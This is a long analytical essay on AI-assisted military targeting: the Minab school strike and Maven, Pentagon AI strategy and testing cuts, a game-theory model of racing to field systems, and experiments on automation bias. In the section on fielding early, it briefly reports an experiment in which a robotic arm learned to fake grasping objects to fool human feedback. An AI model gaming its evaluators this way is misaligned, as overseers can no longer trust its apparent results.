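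By September, officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry were telling Bloomberg that the strike resulted from an accumulation of smaller decisions. They named overreliance on AI as a factor, along with the rushed schedule, gaps in information and cuts to civilian-harm staff. These sources were better placed than those who spoke in March, but they were anonymous, could share only part of what they knew, and worked for an institution that might prefer to put some of the blame on its software. They said the site went into Maven with the wrong classification and came out as one of the recommended targets for the first day. It is not clear whether the software or its users made that recommendation. The officials did not claim that Maven had mistaken a school for a base.

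Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. People familiar with its contracts broadly agreed with this division of responsibility. The claim about fault is correct on the public evidence if "at fault" means that the software malfunctioned. But neither claim addresses the officials' criticism, because people can trust a program to do something it was not designed to do even when it works as designed. Palantir also had employees at Centcom's headquarters to keep the software running, so it had some opportunity to learn what users expected.

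These accounts contradict each other less than the headlines suggest. An accurate record would have prevented the strike on the school, with or without Maven. It is harder to say whether the strike would have happened without Maven. The bad record would still have existed, but if staff had needed hours rather than minutes to prepare lists, they might have prepared fewer targets for the first day, and a low-priority fixed site might have been left for later. The best argument that AI contributed is therefore about speed and misplaced trust, which the House Democrats' question about who identified the school does not quite address.

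It would be misleading to defend the system by citing one known mistake in 13,000 targets, an error rate below 0.01 percent. That figure counts only the mistake that became famous, and Bloomberg has reported other incidents of civilian casualties in the months since. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the other targets had outdated records, or how many of those records happened to be right.

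### After the strike

Palantir has since added the kind of check that Centcom staff had expected. According to a person familiar with the work, Maven can now re-examine the underlying intelligence, look for reasons to disqualify a target, and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. The person said it had already caught some anomalies. Palantir built the check within months, which suggests that it was technically feasible before the war. Its value depends on how many bad records it misses and how many good ones it flags, and Palantir has not published either figure. If it flags too many good records, commanders in a hurry may override it as they overrode the databases.

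Some targeting experts want to go further by automatically comparing targets with public mapping services such as Google Maps and having a person review any discrepancy. This check would have had a fair chance of flagging a school with a public presence, but it would be less likely to flag a clinic or shelter that is not on a map.

The first two stages of the US military's damage assessment, finished within a week, indicated that a US strike had hit the school. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and intelligence. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, published by CNN, reported that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, although it almost always follows a noteworthy strike. A US official said that the separate formal investigation replaced it. One of Cohen's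 sources suspected it was because a 2025 DIA assessment had contradicted President Trump's claims about strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, and the agency's director later lost his job.

Cohen's sources also said that Centcom had allowed only a handful of officers to see the interviews with service members. That kept possible lessons from other commanders who were still carrying out strikes. The US official attributed the delay to the complexity of the case, which involved several layers of mistakes going back years. This is a fair reason to take time over assigning blame, but it does not explain why commanders could not have been given a short warning about outdated records in the meantime.

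The strike also came up in Congress on 16 September, when the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission held the hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment and two other institutions. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses argued human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that AI supports. Minab is a good example even though the original error was human. The process required a senior officer's approval because the record was old, but the officer could give it without anyone obtaining newer information.

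The investigator submitted a report to Centcom in April, according to members of Congress. In June, senators tried to block Hegseth's travel funds until the Pentagon handed over its findings (ABC News, *Senators seek to block Hegseth travel funds until Pentagon releases report*, 2026). Trump said in July that it was "possible" that old intelligence or an error by US forces had led to the strike, but doubted that any report could be conclusive. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime.

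In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that the Pentagon planned to delay publication until after the elections at the earliest. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the final report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. That deadline would have little force while the Pentagon maintained, as it did in October, that the investigation was still going on. By early December 2026, it had apparently still not released the report.

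## The Pentagon's decision to put speed first

Seven weeks before the Minab strike, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the whole US military that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wrote this in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (2026), a six-page memorandum dated 9 January. (Department of War is the administration's name for the Department of Defense.) Nothing published links the memorandum to the choice of targets in Iran. But Hegseth's sentence applies to every AI system the department uses, including those whose error rates nobody has measured, whereas the people who accepted errors in Patriot, Maven and Lavender were dealing with one system at a time.

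### What "imperfect alignment" means

Hegseth did not define the phrase, and the memorandum contains no error rate or accuracy target. AI researchers use the word "alignment" fairly narrowly. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, defines it as ensuring that AI systems pursue the objectives people intended. A system with the right objective can still make mistakes, which CNAS treats as unreliability. Software that overlooks a tank in the snow is unreliable, but it is misaligned only if it has learned to look for the wrong thing. Making misaligned software more capable may only make it better at finding the wrong targets. Lavender may have had both faults. If its developers did include civil defence workers among their examples of Hamas operatives, a more capable version could have found even more of them.

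In this technical sense of "alignment", Hegseth's sentence does not cover ordinary error rates. Officials also use the word to mean agreement between offices, and Hegseth may have partly meant that. He complained about slow committees immediately before repeating the comparison in the speech that announced the strategy (Department of War, *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*). CNAS takes the phrase in its technical sense, which is more likely in a document about AI models.

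Other parts of the memorandum apply to error rates. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate and tells them to approach "risk tradeoffs" as if the country were at war. An official who wanted to field a system without measuring its errors would find more support in these passages than in the famous sentence. Hegseth also promised at SpaceX to judge AI models by whether they were "factually accurate". The memorandum's closest equivalent is an order for benchmarks of "model objectivity", which appears beside a ban on ideological "tuning". Such benchmarks could detect politically slanted answers without measuring how many buildings a model mislabels.

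### Waivers, the 30-day target and the measures of success

The memorandum created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly under the Pentagon's head of research and engineering and can waive "non-statutory requirements". The board can set aside the department's own rules, which appear to include many of its rules for testing AI, but not laws passed by Congress. The law professor Jessica Tillipman told WashingtonExec (2026) that the strategy does not mention compensating controls for these waivers. A compensating control is a substitute safeguard, such as a small supervised trial in place of a full test.

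Even Kane and Chaudhry, who criticise the strategy, say that removing many of the barriers not required by law was long overdue. They report that getting permission to run software on a government network can take 12 to 18 months. Parts of the military are supposed to accept each other's security reviews, but they often repeat them in full.

Hegseth also told the Chief Digital and AI Office, which leads the department's AI work, to arrange with vendors for the latest models to reach users within 30 days of public release. The ability to meet this deadline became a primary criterion for buying models. Tillipman called it "an extraordinary pace" for a department that had spent years building its testing frameworks. The target makes a longer wait look like a failure, although it does not oblige commanders to use every new model in a targeting cell by then.

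Thirty days is long enough for some useful tests. If a unit kept 2,000 correctly labelled images from its own area, it could run a new model on them in a day and see whether it recognised fewer tanks than the old one. But a month is too short to find out whether officers check the model's output less carefully after six months of use.

The memorandum's main measures of progress are "deployment velocity" and the length of a work cycle, which officials report to the deputy secretary every month. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* describes a strategy that measures success by the rate of adoption, not by reliability or performance. This is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also asked for measures of usage and "mission impact", and future funding depends mainly on those. But the memorandum does not define mission impact. If it meant the number of targets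 produced, as it apparently did for the Israeli targets division, errors would not reduce the score. A manager who took three more weeks to check 200 flagged objects would look slower in the next monthly report, which would not show the mistakes this prevented unless somebody counted them.

The strategy sets the same pace for very different work. One of its seven priority projects, GenAI.mil, gives commercial AI models to three million military and civilian staff, many of whom presumably use them for paperwork. A person can correct a bad draft of a contract the next morning. Another project, Agent Network, develops AI agents for decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Not all the projects have kept to the timetable. Kane and Chaudhry report that the department missed its July deadline for their first demonstrations.

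### Assurance in Memorandum 11

President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It applies to the intelligence agencies as well as the military and gives more attention to whether AI works. One of its four pillars is adoption "without delay". Another is assurance, which requires AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

| Term | Definition in Memorandum 11, shortened | Bearing on errors |
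|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | Covers error rates, but somebody else must set the requirement |
| Robustness | Maintains a level of performance in varied circumstances, including unintended ones | Covers distribution shift |
| Steerability | People can shape its internal behaviour towards given objectives | Close to alignment in the technical sense |
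| Controllability | People can monitor it and take corrective action | Covers finding and correcting errors during use |

These definitions are much clearer than "imperfect alignment", and they separate a system's objectives from its error rate. But they contain no numbers, so a targeting program with 60 percent recall could count as reliable if the requirement was 55 percent.

Trump ordered testing but did not say that it must come before use. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* interprets the standard as requiring tests before deployment and monitoring afterwards, which is reasonable but stricter than the text. The memorandum gave the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until early October, to submit standard test methods for review. Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum provided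 no money for assurance and did not identify the office responsible for it. They also write that it requires new models to be deployed within a month. The published text contains no such deadline, only an order to update procurement within 120 days so that agencies can adopt new models quickly.

The memorandum also gave Hegseth 90 days to update the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. Breaking Defense (2026) described the future of the department's most important policy on AI safety guardrails as a big unanswered question. A Pentagon board presumably cannot waive an order from the president, but it might waive the department's own rules for carrying it out.

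### Cuts to the operational testing office

Before either memorandum, Hegseth had made cuts to the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the office best placed to provide independent evidence. Congress created it in 1983 after a series of weapons failures, according to *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group. The office approves plans for testing weapons under realistic conditions, confirms that the tests took place, and reports the results to the defence secretary and Congress. The law bars manufacturers from taking part in these tests. A secretary can still buy a weapon with serious faults, but the report leaves a record of what the secretary knew.

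In the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), dated 27 May, Hegseth ordered the office cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He allowed seven days to issue dismissal notices and end contractor support. Hegseth wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reports a drop from about 94 staff to 46, in addition to 100 to 200 contractors.

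The office later regained some posts. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, shows 89 civilian posts before the order, 30 just after it and 45 in January 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 authorised posts. Responsible Statecraft reports that the Pentagon proposed cutting the office's funds by two-thirds in the 2027 budget.

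The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, after four years between 237 and 266. Some had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office decided that still others no longer needed its oversight. Even so, the office now has 3.8 programmes for each civilian post, up from 3.0. Staff told GAO that they had more programmes than before, some in unfamiliar fields, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

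The critics mostly cite conventional weapons. POGO points to the Army's new XM7 rifle, which the office had found unlikely to complete a 72-hour mission without a critical failure. Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross complained that Hegseth had offered no analysis to justify the cuts. Neither case shows that an AI targeting tool went untested because of the cuts.

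The greater danger for AI tools is that they never reach the list. Military Times reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on a Pentagon acquisition route for rapid fielding. The reorganisation also abolished the unit that handled emerging technologies. Operational tests can find problems early. For example, Patriot's problems with friendly aircraft appeared in realistic exercises years before the war.

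### The argument for fielding early

Hegseth said in November 2025: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." Buying faulty equipment wastes money, but going to war with poor equipment could mean defeat. CFR, in an article on defence acquisition, agrees that falling behind is now a far greater risk than overspending, but warns that reform will fail if it undermines testing. In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, the team defending the current approach argued that technological inferiority is the most dangerous risk and that moving first is the best deterrent. The opposing team accepted that speed was crucial but feared that it would lead to escalation.

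Delay can also leave troops with worse tools. A new AI system should be compared with what troops have now, not with a perfect system. At Minab, they had the old target database, which was overdue for replacement, among their tools, so slow procurement contributed to the strike. If approval takes 18 months and developers release a better model every few months, troops will receive an obsolete model even if every reviewer does good work. CFR's *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?* adds that a shrinking workforce might soon be unable to do its work the old way and still lack the AI to do it differently.

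The remaining argument, which Drew Cukor also made for Maven, is that using a system reveals its faults. Hegseth wants quick feedback from operators across the department, which works for faults they can see, such as Maven's flickering marks. CNAS describes an experiment in which a robotic arm, trained on human feedback to grasp objects, learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to grasp the object. Officers could easily be fooled in the same way by a targeting system that made convincing but wrong recommendations, especially if nobody investigated whom the strikes had hit. More testing before release would not remove this problem, because testers can be fooled too.

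### A race with two players

A game can model the fear of a rival, with each side either testing a system before fielding it or fielding it early. Let *g* be the gain from being the only side with the system, *d* the loss from being the only side without it, and *c* the harm from the errors that testing would have prevented. If both sides test first, each scores zero. The table uses the invented values *g* = 4, *d* = 5 and *c* = 2.

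| | Rival tests first | Rival fields early |
|---|---|---|
| United States tests first | US 0, rival 0 | US −5, rival +2 |
| United States fields early | US +2, rival −5 | US −2, rival −2 |

If the rival fields early, the United States loses 2 by doing the same and 5 by testing first. If the rival tests first, the United States gains 2 by fielding early and nothing by testing first. The United States therefore does better by fielding early in both cases, and so does the rival. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both sides field early and lose 2 when they would have lost nothing if both had tested first.

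The result depends on two comparisons:

$$\text{field early if the rival does, when } d > c \qquad \text{field early if the rival tests, when } g > c$$

If *g* were only 1, the United States would field early only if it expected the rival to do so. If each side could then convince the other that it was testing, both would have reason to keep testing. If *d* were 1, testing before fielding would be best even against a rival that rushed. Hegseth's sentence amounts to claiming that *d* is greater than *c*, but the memorandum gives no evidence about the size of either.

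Whether testing is worthwhile depends heavily on how long it takes. If being a year behind does 5 units of harm, and shorter delays do proportionally less, six weeks of testing would do about 0.6 units of harm and prevent errors that would do 2. Testing would be worthwhile if it took up to nearly five months, or about two and a half months if it prevented only half of the errors. The argument for speed is therefore much stronger against an 18-month approval process than against a six-week test, but the memorandum calls both blockers.

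The estimate of *c* also depends on whose losses a commander counts. A commander will certainly include friendly pilots, but may give little weight to civilians in another country. Competition can distort the estimate further. Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, published by the National Defense University, warn that pressure to adopt AI quickly can reduce institutions' tolerance for deep evaluation. A force that stops measuring its errors may come to believe that *c* is small only because it has no evidence to the contrary.

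### Does an unreliable system give an advantage?

The values of *g* and *d* are based on the assumption that the system helps whoever has it. Maven saved labour, which suggests that even a system that makes many errors can help, provided people can discard the false detections.

There is also evidence against putting speed first. The United States fielded Maven early but gained nothing from it until the operators in Somalia agreed to reconnect it. Kane and Chaudhry argue that the military that integrates AI most broadly will lead, and that operators bypass tools they do not trust. If they are right, testing helps a military win the race, because commanders are more likely to rely on a system that has passed a credible test.

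Unreliable systems can also damage the side that uses them, as Patriot's friendly-fire incidents showed. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that lower safety thresholds for military AI lead to a race to the bottom that harms US security. In The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down Our Red October Moment for AI*, a former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency compares the Pentagon's approach to a scene in the film *The Hunt for Red October*. A submarine captain switches off the safety features on his torpedoes to gain an edge, and one of them turns back and sinks his own boat.

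The same limits apply to a rival. If China fielded a targeting system that its officers ignored, or that wasted missiles on decoys, the United States would lose little by spending another two months on its own. Chinese commanders' views on reliability are therefore important to the argument, but the American documents hardly address them. Hegseth's memorandum refers to "adversaries" and does not name China. In Memorandum 11, Trump asserts, without giving evidence, that competitors use AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", and orders the intelligence agencies to study foreign AI more closely.

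CNAS reports that the People's Liberation Army has been looking to integrate language models across its command and intelligence systems. That interest doesn't show how many errors Chinese commanders would tolerate. They may accept more than American commanders would, but an army under close political control also has reason to distrust software whose behaviour it cannot predict. The case for matching Chinese speed would be stronger if its supporters could show that China was skipping the tests.

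### Ukraine's front line

War makes delay more harmful, which raises *d* in the game. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that a persistent conflict could lead forces to accept weaker alignment if stronger alignment reduces capability, speed or autonomy, though it presents this as a mechanism that still needs empirical testing. Hegseth asked officials to act as if they were at war, as Ukrainian drone makers actually are.

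Ihor Matviyuk directs Aero Center, a Ukrainian company that builds semi-autonomous drones and uses them at the front. Its software does more than support decisions, but it has to recognise targets in the same way as decision-support software. Matviyuk told Military Times that automatic targeting catches "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. This is one developer's rough estimate of recall, and it does not include a false-alarm rate.

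A system that misses many targets can still save work, as with Maven, if people keep looking for the rest. Matviyuk considers autonomous targeting most effective in massive offensives, when enemy vehicles are moving in the open.

The biggest difference between a front line and a city is in false alarms. In a hypothetical example, software flags 45 percent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 2 percent of everything else.

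| | Military vehicles | Other vehicles | Correct flags | False flags | False share of flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front line | 100 | 50 | 45 | 1 | 2% |
| City | 100 | 10,000 | 45 | 200 | 82% |

The software is the same in both places, but in the city most of the vehicles it flags are civilian. Each false alarm is also likely to do more harm there. At the front, the one false alarm might be a wreck, and attacking it would waste a drone that soldiers needed elsewhere, while a false alarm in the city might be a family car. A threshold that makes sense for a trench line could therefore be indefensible in a city a few kilometres away, even for a commander who valued every life equally.

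Such risks exist at the front line too. Some civilians stay in villages close to the fighting, and soldiers may be wounded or trying to surrender. Both armies also use Soviet-designed vehicles, so a system could mistake a friendly tank for an enemy one. The companies therefore keep a person in control of the strike. Matviyuk said that the operator always commands the final hit "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow", and every other Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times described the same practice. They have an interest in appearing careful, and Matviyuk also wants operators to do less of the work over time. Still, these companies face more immediate pressure than the Pentagon did in January 2026, and by their own account they have kept this check.

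Military Times suggests that Iran's fixed military sites may suit automatic targeting better than most Ukrainian positions because they are much less concealed. Software could easily find a large building there, but, as at Minab, finding it would not reveal who was using it.

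## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's errors

Armed forces and their suppliers often answer questions about a system's errors by pointing to the person who reviews its output. The IDF said its analysts examine each target independently, and Ukrainian drone companies say an operator always commands the final hit. The protection this gives depends on how many of the machine's errors the reviewers catch and how many correct outputs they reject. Neither number is public for any of the systems described so far. Experiments can estimate both, though few have used military personnel.

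### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias produces two kinds of mistake. In an error of commission, a person acts on a system's wrong advice. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. The second may have happened at Minab if staff assumed a record was current because Maven had not flagged it.

Algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, sometimes despite evidence that the machine is more reliable, can kill people. In 1988 the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the ship's combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft and the crew rejected the identification. Kreps (2025), in *AI on the Frontline*, describes the signals as ambiguous and says that the crew misread them under stress, which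 would be a different failure from algorithm aversion. In both accounts, the crew's judgement was more at fault than the machine.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure these tendencies, uses a definition of good reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly. A reviewer who rejects many recommendations is therefore not necessarily a good one, since rejecting all of them would catch every error but make the system useless.

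### What review does to an error rate

In a hypothetical example, software makes 1,000 recommendations, and 100 of them are wrong. Reviewers reject 30 of the wrong ones and 45 of the correct ones.

| | Rejected | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Correct recommendations | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 75 | 925 | 1,000 |

Of the 925 approved recommendations, 70 are still wrong, so review has reduced the error rate only modestly, from 10 percent to 7.6 percent.

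The reviewers also made more mistakes than the software. They approved 70 wrong recommendations and rejected 45 correct ones, 115 mistakes in all, while approving everything would have produced 100. The review prevented 30 wrong approvals but lost 45 targets, so it did more good than harm if a wrong approval is more than one and a half times as bad as a lost target. Most people would put that ratio far higher for a strike on a family home.

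People reviewing software's decisions can do worse than the software alone. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* describes five earlier experiments in which people decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with help from a simulated recognition system. The help made people more accurate, but they never did as well as the system would have done alone, because they overturned some of its correct decisions and accepted some of its errors.

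The invented example follows a general formula. With *e* for the software's error rate, *c* for the share of errors that reviewers catch and *w* for the share of correct recommendations that they wrongly reject:

$$\text{error rate after review} = \frac{e\,(1-c)}{e\,(1-c) + (1-e)(1-w)}$$

If *w* stays at 5 percent, reviewers would have to catch 55 of the 100 errors to lower the rate to 5 percent, and 91 to lower it to 1 percent. Adding a second, equally good reviewer lowers the rate only to 5.7 percent, even if the two reviewers' mistakes are independent. If both rely on the same outdated record, the second may catch almost no additional errors.

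Better review takes time. One Israeli officer described taking 20 seconds to check each of Lavender's targets. At that rate, 1,000 recommendations take less than six hours. At 30 minutes each they take 500 hours, or a ten-hour day for 50 analysts. Suppose the longer review catches 80 errors instead of 30. The extra 494 hours then prevent 50 wrong approvals, or about ten hours of work for each. That is a lot for a unit that is short of analysts, but it is worth doing to avoid bombing the wrong house.

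A force could save time by concentrating on doubtful cases. Kreps proposes standard rules under which it could act immediately on a high-confidence identification, but would need human review for a medium-confidence one and more intelligence for a low-confidence one. This works only if the software's confidence is a good guide to its accuracy, which it was not in the Air Force's test of its target-recognition program.

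### West Point cadets and the general public

*What is Human in Judgment?* tests how people respond to wrong advice in a simple military task. In May 2025, the director of a compulsory course at the US Military Academy at West Point invited the 529 cadets on it by email, and 236 took part. The researchers compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under with some university education, drawn from a 2022 survey in nine countries.

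Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings, the shape of the wing tips and the tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds they could see enough to find the right answer. In some of the harder ones, an obstruction completely hid one of the three features.

After each first answer, most participants received advice from what the survey called either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The survey described this adviser as either extensively tested for these conditions or still undergoing testing. The advice was right or wrong at random, and participants could then keep or change their answer. In a ninth of the rounds, on average, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

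| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice rounds answered correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Same, as a share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice, adjusted for differences between the groups | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Classed as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |
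| Changed answer when the adviser was "extensively tested" | 8.5% | 11.7% |
| Changed answer when the adviser was "still undergoing testing" | 4.6% | 11.4% |

The cadets gave in to wrong advice about half as often as the public. Their rate was 8.3 percent, with a 95 percent interval of 4.4 to 12.1 percent. The public's interval was 15.0 to 21.3 percent, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

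Cadets would catch fewer than 92 percent of a machine's errors, because the 8.3 percent leaves out cadets who had already made the same mistake as the machine. The AI's advice was presumably wrong in about 258 of the 516 easy rounds that included it. If the cadets' first answers were right 77 percent of the time, as in practice, they started with the wrong answer in about 59 of those 258 rounds. They gave up a right answer after seeing the advice in another 20. On this rough estimate, they missed about 31 percent of the machine's errors. In the invented example above, that would leave an error rate of 3.5 percent after review. This is much better than 7.6 percent, but the cadets were judging pictures that contained the answer.

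The figures for algorithm aversion are harder to interpret. The researchers counted cadets as rejecting correct advice in 229 of the roughly 258 rounds in which the advice was right, or nearly nine in ten. That rate seems too high to reflect distrust alone, and it probably includes many cadets who already had the right answer and had no reason to change it. Without them, the rejection rate might be closer to half, though that estimate depends heavily on how accurate the cadets' first answers were. The researchers acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's own answer. This weakens their finding that people reject correct advice more often than they follow wrong advice.

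The cadets paid attention to how well tested the adviser was, while the public hardly did. That contrast is more reliable than the exact percentages, because a summary table in the paper gives overall switching rates about twice as high as those in the text. Paying attention to testing is sensible if the claim of testing is true, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the other. A force that describes software as tested after testing it only in another climate could mislead its most attentive officers in the same way.

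It is also unclear why the groups differed. The public did barely better than guessing during practice, and someone who is guessing has little reason to stick to a first answer. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but they say they cannot prove that military training caused it. The public had also answered three years before the other group, when fewer people had used AI. The experiment covered only errors of commission, so it shows nothing about targets that a system misses or warnings it fails to give.

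Earlier experiments gave less reassuring results. The public sample comes from Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 survey of 9,000 adults, which found a pattern like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are more confident than they should be. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) had people identify enemies and civilians in a simulated drone mission, with a robot that gave random advice. When the robot disagreed with them, participants in the first experiment changed their identification 58.3 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent. They had to remember symbols on images that flashed past in 650 milliseconds, so their own evidence was weak and they could not check it. Holbrook and colleagues did not intend the task to represent real target identification.

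### Experiments with military personnel

The largest experiment found that military personnel trusted AI less than they trusted people. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, an Israeli law lecturer, and two colleagues built a replica of a military targeting system. They tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026). Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians might die, Shereshevsky writes in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026). The researchers found no automation bias.

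This is good evidence against the assumption that officers will automatically defer to a computer. It is weaker evidence that they catch errors, because it compares approval rates for two sources of intelligence. If reviewers rejected an extra fifth of all AI recommendations, right and wrong alike, there would be fewer mistaken strikes, but the same share of strikes would be mistaken.

The gap between human and AI sources disappeared when participants received more detailed information. A commenter on Schneier on Security who had read the paper described this information as three points of source data for each scenario. The researchers say that such explanations led to more thoughtful evaluation. But in a civilian experiment, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model made people rely on its predictions more, much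 of the increase came on wrong predictions, and accuracy did not meaningfully improve. An explanation probably helps reviewers more when it gives them facts they can check than when it only makes a recommendation sound convincing.

In one experiment, Australian officer cadets seem to have ignored a machine's labels altogether. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield*, showed 81 cadets short videos in which a stranger approached friendly soldiers. The cadets could shoot by clicking a mouse, but their orders required positive identification of hostile intent. Some videos had labels like those of object-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. The labels made no statistically significant difference to the cadets' decisions.

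The instructions had warned the cadets that labels could be wrong, and the cadets could see the stranger. That may have protected them from wrong labels, but it also meant that correct labels did not help. In one set of videos, cadets made more wrong decisions when the stranger held a camera than when he held a rifle, and a correct label did not significantly change this. But with only 81 participants, Dobos and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect.

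Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, analysed results from 36 trained, active-duty operators in a US Navy experiment. The operators searched sonar images for threats on the seabed over more than 24 hours without sleep. Software highlighted possible targets, but it produced false alarms and missed real targets. With this help, the operators' detection accuracy held steady as they grew more tired, but their confidence became a poorer guide to whether they were right. This matters because the Navy uses operators' confidence ratings to decide what to send to confirm or destroy a threat.

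The experiment shows why a supervisor should not assume that a tired reviewer who sounds certain has checked carefully. It does not establish that the software protected the operators from fatigue, because they never worked without it while tired.

Attitude surveys cannot settle whether people catch a machine's errors. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in 2023 which features would make them trust AI in strategic decisions. They trusted a system more if it was more precise, was under some human control and had international oversight. These preferences are sensible, but an officer who holds them can still approve a bad recommendation at the end of a long shift.

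### When review helps

Reviewers do better if they judge a case before seeing the machine's answer. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the model had answered wrongly. Seeing the model's two best answers helped people where the model was right but gave no meaningful benefit where it was wrong. People who worked on parts of a question without seeing the model's answers did not show this pattern. In targeting, an analyst could describe a building from recent images before learning how the database classified it. An analyst who saw the school in Minab this way might have noticed the football pitch and painted walls without a naval base in mind.

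Having more time to decide also helps. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on medical pathology, time pressure did not make automation bias more frequent, but it appeared to make its effects worse. People moved their estimates closer to the AI's, even when the AI was wrong. The researchers say their method of simulating time pressure may have affected the result. If the same happens in targeting, counting how often officers change their minds would underestimate the harm from rushing them.

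Even a reviewer with good evidence and enough time needs the authority to refuse. *What is Human in Judgment?* points out that if standing procedures tell personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, senior commanders are at fault, not the operator's psychology. Abraham's sources described such pressure from superiors to trust Lavender, and the training of Patriot crews had a similar effect. The researchers also suggest that early reports of checks lasting only seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels commanders had accepted. If so, training individual officers to resist automation bias would not have solved the main problem.

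Some errors are also much easier to see than others. Anyone can tell that a cloud is not a school bus. Pfaff (2026) argues in *From Reliability to Fit*, a US Army War College commentary, that people can in principle verify whether software has identified an enemy vehicle correctly, but cannot verify a prediction of what the enemy will do. Lavender's ratings fall somewhere in between, because membership in an armed group is a fact, but an officer cannot establish it by listening to a voice.

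Pfaff also cites the argument that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable, because people stop checking it. But a more reliable system does not always let more errors through. If better software makes 50 errors in 1,000 recommendations instead of 100, and complacent reviewers catch none of them, 50 errors get through, compared with 70 in the earlier example. The danger grows if the force uses the improvement to justify many more strikes, or if conditions change and the errors return after people have stopped checking.

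### From survey tasks to combat

The biggest difference between these experiments and an operations room may be how often the machine is wrong. The West Point advice was wrong half the time, while a targeting officer might see one error in ten recommendations, or one in a hundred. Smith and colleagues cite research showing that people searching images tend to stop too early when targets are rare. Reviewers looking for rare errors could easily do the same, so they may catch a smaller share of errors than the cadets did. If software raises many false alarms, people may instead start to ignore it, even when it is correct.

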